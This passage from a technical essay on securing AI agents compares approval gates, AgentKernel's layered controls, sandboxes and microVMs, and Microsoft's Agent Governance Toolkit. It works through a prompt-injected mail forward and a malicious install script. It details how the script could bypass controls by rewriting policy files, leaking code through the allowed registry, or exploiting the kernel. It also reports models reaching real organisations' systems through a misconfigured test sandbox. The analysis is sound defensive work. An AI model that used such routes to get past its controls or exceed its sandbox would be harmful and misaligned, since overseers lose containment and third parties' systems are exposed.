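For comparison, Jing told three hosted models to require approval before any dangerous action and gave them a sample of the cases. Between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised actions got through, depending on the model. These figures overstate how unsafely the models behaved, because they count a request for confirmation as letting the action through. Inconsistency was a clearer problem. When a model judged the same case five times at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, whereas the gate always gives the same answer for the same action and policy.

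Separate roles help with the forwarded letter only if the policy singles it out. The gate checks the proposed action, not the text that led to it, so a rule that allows outgoing mail also allows the attacker's message. If the policy required approval for outside addresses, a person would see the recipient and the exact text, but would also have to review every ordinary outside message. As with elevation, a person is a safer approver than a second agent that has read the same mailbox.

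The auditor cannot recall a sent letter, but if the log is complete, it can help the person find out what happened. In Jing's tests, the log lost 31.32% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once. Adding a file lock fixed the problem.

### How AgentKernel combines these controls

*AgentKernel* brings source labels, information-flow rules and staged execution into one design. It starts with permissions. Three parties limit what an agent may do, and the agent gets only what all three allow:

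S(effective) = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

Suppose the developer of the mail assistant allows reading, sending and deleting, and the operator allows reading and sending. If the person asks for a summary, the context should allow only reading, so the assistant cannot forward the letter. If the person adds "and answer anything urgent", the context allows sending again, and the other controls have to stop the attack.

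In that case, the stranger's message arrives with a low-trust label, and filters look for signs of an injection. If the assistant still tries to forward the letter, the attempt meets four layers:

1. Fixed rules check the tool, its arguments and the agent's permissions. Sending mail is allowed, so the call may pass.
2. For unclear or high-impact actions, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it can ask a person. This is the layer most likely to stop the letter.
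3. Code in the host's kernel restricts the tool's processes to a list of files and network destinations drawn up for that call. The mail server is on the list, so this layer does not help.
4. After the action, an audit compares what happened with the agent's plan and would report the extra message.

Jing's gate contains no language model, so persuasive text cannot change its decisions, but it also cannot assess whether forwarding a letter fits a request for a summary. AgentKernel's second layer can assess this, but that ability may also let an attacker manipulate its decisions.

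The third layer does more against the stranger's script in the build example because it covers every process the script starts and pauses any that goes beyond the list. It would also pause a legitimate build process that needed a file nobody had predicted.

AgentKernel also labels each item in an agent's memory according to the text it came from. A single session might contain a harmless preference, a private email and a page from an untrusted website. If everything from the session shared one label, all of it would have to be marked both untrusted and secret, and the agent could use very little of it. Separate labels keep more of the memory usable, but an attacker who makes it unclear which source an item came from may get a false statement stored as trusted.

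The case for AgentKernel is based on its design, with no measured rates for attacks or false refusals to compare with those of SEAgent, PFI and Jing's system. Scripts may also be able to bypass it. If the agent's scripts can read a file containing the mail password, a script can log in directly to the mail server, which is a permitted destination, and send the letter without making a tool call.

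## One unexpected code execution under four kinds of enforcement

Suppose the package missing from the build is in the official registry, and the agent asks to install it, as a careful developer might. But an attacker has taken over a smaller package that this one depends on and added an install script, which the package manager runs automatically.

Nobody has misled the model, so defences against prompt injection have nothing to detect. The external controls that the security company Sophos recommends for containing a compromised model are just as important here.

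The script attempts five things:

- reading the developer's credentials;
- contacting the attacker's server;
- changing the agent's own policy file;
- exhausting the machine's memory, processor time or disk;
- attacking the kernel.

It could run in any of four settings:

- No ring: the harness runs the installation under the developer's account.
- In-process ring check: Microsoft's toolkit runs in the harness, under the same account. The agent has a score of 0.80 and is in Ring 2. The operator has declared package installation reversible, because an uninstall command exists, so it requires only Ring 2.
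- Process sandbox: the host's kernel confines the installation to a copy of the project, with no network. The harness has already downloaded the packages without running their scripts.
- MicroVM: the installation runs in a new microVM with a copy of the project. Its only network route is a proxy on the host that allows the package registry.

| Effect | No ring | In-process ring check | Process sandbox | MicroVM with outside proxy |
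|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads credentials | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the script's files and environment contain no credentials | Fails if the microVM contains no credentials |
| Contacts the attacker's server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the script also has no access to a program outside that can connect for it | Fails if the proxy is the only route and the attacker cannot receive data through an allowed site |
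| Changes the policy file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the script cannot write to the file | Fails if the file stays on the host and the harness never replaces it with a copy from the microVM |
| Exhausts the machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the operator has limited memory, processor time, processes and disk | Fails if the microVM's limits, including disk, leave enough for the host |
| Takes over the host's kernel | Succeeds if the account can reach an exploitable bug | Same as with no ring | Fails if neither the permitted system calls nor the sandbox's set-up program has an exploitable bug | Fails if neither the hypervisor nor the device program has an exploitable bug |

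The first two columns assume that the developer's account owns its login keys and the policy file, as is usual on a personal machine. Tool servers often run under that account too. *Agent Security*, an online guide, notes that MCP servers run with the permissions of the user who starts them and recommends an operating-system sandbox for each one.

### When the ring check stops the script

The ring check's one guarantee is that the script never runs if the agent is in Ring 3 and can start programs only through the toolkit. None of the five effects then occurs, but the build stays broken.

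An accurate descriptor would require Ring 1 and so stop the agent at 0.80, but not a Ring 1 agent or the developer.

The toolkit also has a supply-chain guard, which is closer to the cause of this attack. According to Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a self-assessment of version 1.1.0, the guard flags packages less than seven days old, packages without a fixed version, and packages with names similar to those of other packages. The guard only reports these packages, but an operator could make the harness refuse them. That would stop some attacks, though not one by a patient attacker who used an established package with a fixed version.

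### Reading credentials and sending them out

With the toolkit in the harness, the script may find more to steal than the developer's login key. Microsoft found in the same self-assessment that the audit log stores the full parameters of every tool call by default, including any passwords. A script that can read the log can collect passwords from earlier tasks.

Credentials can also remain available after a task ends. Microsoft's example is an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next, because the toolkit does not track or revoke credentials. If the harness keeps that token in an environment variable, a program the harness starts will normally inherit it.

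Besides hiding the home folder, the operator therefore has to clear the environment, remove secrets from the project copy and keep the audit log out of the sandbox. If the build needs a key, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold it, as AnthusAI's *Threat Modeling and Guardrails* also recommends.

Turning off the network prevents the script from contacting the attacker directly, but the script can still reach the network through another program. For example, if it can send commands to Docker on the host, it can start a container that has a network connection.

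The script could still leak the project's source code by publishing it as a new package on the registry, the one site the microVM's proxy allows. The proxy therefore has to allow only downloads.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed mitigation is never to let an agent have all three. The install script is untrusted content, so the operator has to remove one of the other two.

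Removing both the credentials and the network connection is safer than removing only one. A script that can read a key but has no network connection could hide the key in a project file that the developer might later publish. A script without credentials could still send out the source code if it has a network connection.

### Changing the policy file

Microsoft's minimal example loads policies from a `policies/` folder, relative to the directory where the program is running. If a developer copies the example and starts the agent in the project folder, the rules are among the files the agent is supposed to edit. A sandbox that allows writes to the project would then let the script change them.

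Without writing a new policy, the script might remove the restrictions at the next start by deleting the policy files, because the policy engine allows every action when no policies are loaded. Strict mode would prevent this, provided the script cannot change that setting too.

Some designs run the policy engine outside the agent's process. In *The Container Was Always There*, suthakamal argues that the agent then cannot override the policy. This is true only if the script cannot edit the policy file. Otherwise, the script can replace the rules with the attacker's, and the engine will enforce them.

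In the microVM, the script can change only a copy of the project. The altered `policies/` folder can still reach the host if the harness copies the finished project back. The harness should exclude that folder, and a person should review the other changes.

### Exhausting the machine

The installation uses one token from the agent's rate limit, no matter how much memory the script then takes. In an April post by mosiddi, Microsoft promised memory caps, processor throttling and a maximum execution time for each ring. But the resource record in Microsoft's May specification has only six fields, which cover the network, files, new processes and simultaneous tools. None limits memory, processor time or disk space.

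A harness could set resource limits when it starts a program, but the kernel would have to enforce them. Linux does this with control groups, which cap the resources a set of processes can use. Landlock, seccomp and namespaces do not replace control groups, so a sandbox without control groups can hide every credential and still let a script freeze the machine.

A microVM's memory and number of virtual processors are fixed when it starts. Its virtual disk may still grow until it fills the host's disk, and several microVMs together may claim more memory than the host has. Even with good limits, the script can use up all the resources inside its own microVM, which makes the build fail but leaves the developer's computer working.

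### Attacking the kernel

The process sandbox leaves the script fewer system calls to exploit, but the program that sets up the sandbox also has to be secure. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), three flaws disclosed in 2025 in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, let code in a container write to protected locations on the host.

If the script takes over the host's kernel, every other guarantee in the process-sandbox column fails, because that kernel enforces the file, network and memory limits.

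The microVM's proxy runs on the host, so it keeps working even if the script takes over the guest kernel. A network filter inside the guest would fail in that case.

### Microsoft's claim to cover the risk

At launch, Microsoft called the toolkit the first "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks", including unexpected code execution. A week later, mosiddi used the milder phrase "designed to help address".

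Microsoft has published two detailed mappings to OWASP's agentic risks, and they give different reasons for their ratings:

- Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, from March 2026, marks the risk as covered by the rings. It also lists limits on processor time, memory and duration, a kill switch, automatic rollback and sandboxed execution.
- Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* rates the coverage as full but does not mention the rings. It credits a tool that reviews source code for unsafe deserialization, along with rules against two Python functions that execute text as code.

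The second mapping's controls would not change any row of the table, because they check the agent's code and the attack comes from a dependency's install script. The first mapping's rings would stop the script only in the cases described above, where the agent's ring is too low to start it.

The claim is therefore true in a narrow sense. The toolkit can prevent some agents from running code, but it doesn't confine code that an agent is allowed to run. Microsoft's documentation supports this reading. In the March mapping, Microsoft tells operators to add other defences in production, and its list of the toolkit's limitations leaves escape attempts to be handled by containers, network policies and access management.

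Microsoft was stricter in its April self-assessment, which used OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models. It rated nine of the ten risks as partly covered and one as out of scope. It counted the rings among the toolkit's strongest controls but rated excessive agency, the risk they address, as only partly covered.

The April assessment also found that many protective modules were not connected to anything that could block an action. None of the adapters that link the toolkit to agent frameworks used the rate limiter, and only the adapter for Microsoft's own Agent Framework had ring enforcement connected. The kill switch could be triggered only by a command typed by a person. Later versions may have fixed these problems, but an operator still has to confirm that the installed adapter calls the ring check.

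### Having a control, passing tests and withstanding attack

A control can exist without enforcing anything. Microsoft traced two earlier incidents to placeholder functions that were supposed to verify trust but always returned "true". Checking only whether the toolkit had a verification function would have missed both.

Conformance tests would catch a placeholder like that if they included a case it should reject. Under Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, an implementation conforms if it passes the project's own test suite at one of three levels. Ring enforcement belongs only to the highest level, Advanced:

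| Toolkit version | Conformance level | Does the level include ring enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Advanced | Yes |
| TypeScript and .NET | Standard | No |
| Rust and Go | Baseline | No |

A company that runs the TypeScript version can therefore truthfully advertise conformance, but its customers can't learn anything about rings from that claim. None of the four outside implementations on the same page is above Standard either.

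The number of tests is not very informative. Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests across the whole toolkit at launch. Microsoft's page for the ring package lists 644 tests, 34 of them for rings, but its counts for individual parts add up to only 264. The online guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* counts 992 conformance tests, including the 80 for the ring specification.

Microsoft requires the tests to check, among other things, whether a score gives the right ring and whether the check denies an action that needs more privilege. An implementation can pass all of these tests while an install script reads a login key, because the specification does not cover what a program does once it is allowed to run.

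A test suite also inherits the gaps in its specification. The specification has no memory limit, so a version without one can pass. Quarantine is also missing from the specification's list of functions that tests must cover. The Python version is at the Advanced level and passes all nine test files, although its quarantine records do not restrict an agent.

Withstanding attack is a stronger property, because an attacker looks for whatever the tests left out. Microsoft's red-team benchmark, with no violations in 30 scenarios, is only weak evidence of it. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is

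1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, this is about 9.5%. That figure assumes the scenarios are a random sample of real attacks, but a real attacker can read the toolkit's source code and choose the attack most likely to work.

### The search for an independent test

No one appears to have published an independent test of the toolkit's rings. The closest evidence is two outside examinations of the toolkit as a whole.

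Microsoft credits red-teamers at Periculo with finding the configuration failures listed in its threat model, but these concern the policy engine, not the rings.

In its review of the toolkit, the consultancy Rubin Lake also mentions an analysis by an outside red team, which listed 15 ways around the toolkit but judged its architecture sound on paper. Rubin Lake doesn't say whether any of the 15 involved the rings. It advises users to assume the findings apply to them until they have checked the version they run.

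A useful test would replace the attacker's script with a harmless one and run it from an agent in each ring. The test script could try to:

- read a decoy key;
- connect to a server that the tester owns;
- add a comment to the policy file;
- use slightly more memory than its limit.

The tester would then judge the results from the server's log, the policy file and the machine's memory use, because the toolkit's log records only the permitted installation.

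The kernel row is harder to test. A tester can confirm that the sandbox refuses certain system calls and that the kernel has the latest security fixes, but no short test can show that the permitted calls contain no unknown bugs.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

An operator could use the ring check, a sandbox and a proxy together. It is tempting to multiply their failure rates. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, multiplication gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one joint failure in 10,000 attempts. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

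P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If one mistake disables both layers, the last term can be close to 1, and the second layer then adds almost nothing.

Suppose a shared mistake disables both layers with probability c, and otherwise each fails independently with probability q. Then

P(one particular layer fails) = c + (1 − c) × q

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q²

The next table keeps each layer's total failure rate at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared mistake.

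| Share of each layer's failures due to the shared mistake | Both layers fail | Expected joint failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

If half of the failures have a shared cause, the two layers fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third layer with the same weakness lowers the joint rate only from 0.503% to 0.500%. Halving the probability of the shared mistake would lower it far more.

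In the build example, a single fault could weaken two controls at once. If the ring check and the sandbox both load their settings from the project folder, one edit can weaken both. If the operator copies the toolkit's list of allowed sites into the proxy, a bad entry allows the same site through both. A container and the process sandbox around it depend on the same host kernel, so one kernel bug may defeat both.

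Attackers also make failures less independent. Someone skilled enough to get past the first layer is more likely than average to get past the second. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of an open-source toolkit before attacking.

Microsoft describes the toolkit as having "multiple independent layers that each address different threat categories". If so, there may be only one layer against a given threat, with no backup if that layer fails. Several of the layers can also run in one process under one account, so a script that can alter that process's files may disable all of them.

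Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, and that the company's models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, which was safe only if the isolation worked.

An operator can reduce shared failures by keeping each layer's settings under a different account and having different people review them. The harness can also run the harmless test script inside the sandbox before every session and block the agent from starting if the script reads the decoy key or reaches the tester's server. The script has to run under the same account and with the same shared folders as the agent's programs, because otherwise it would test a different boundary.
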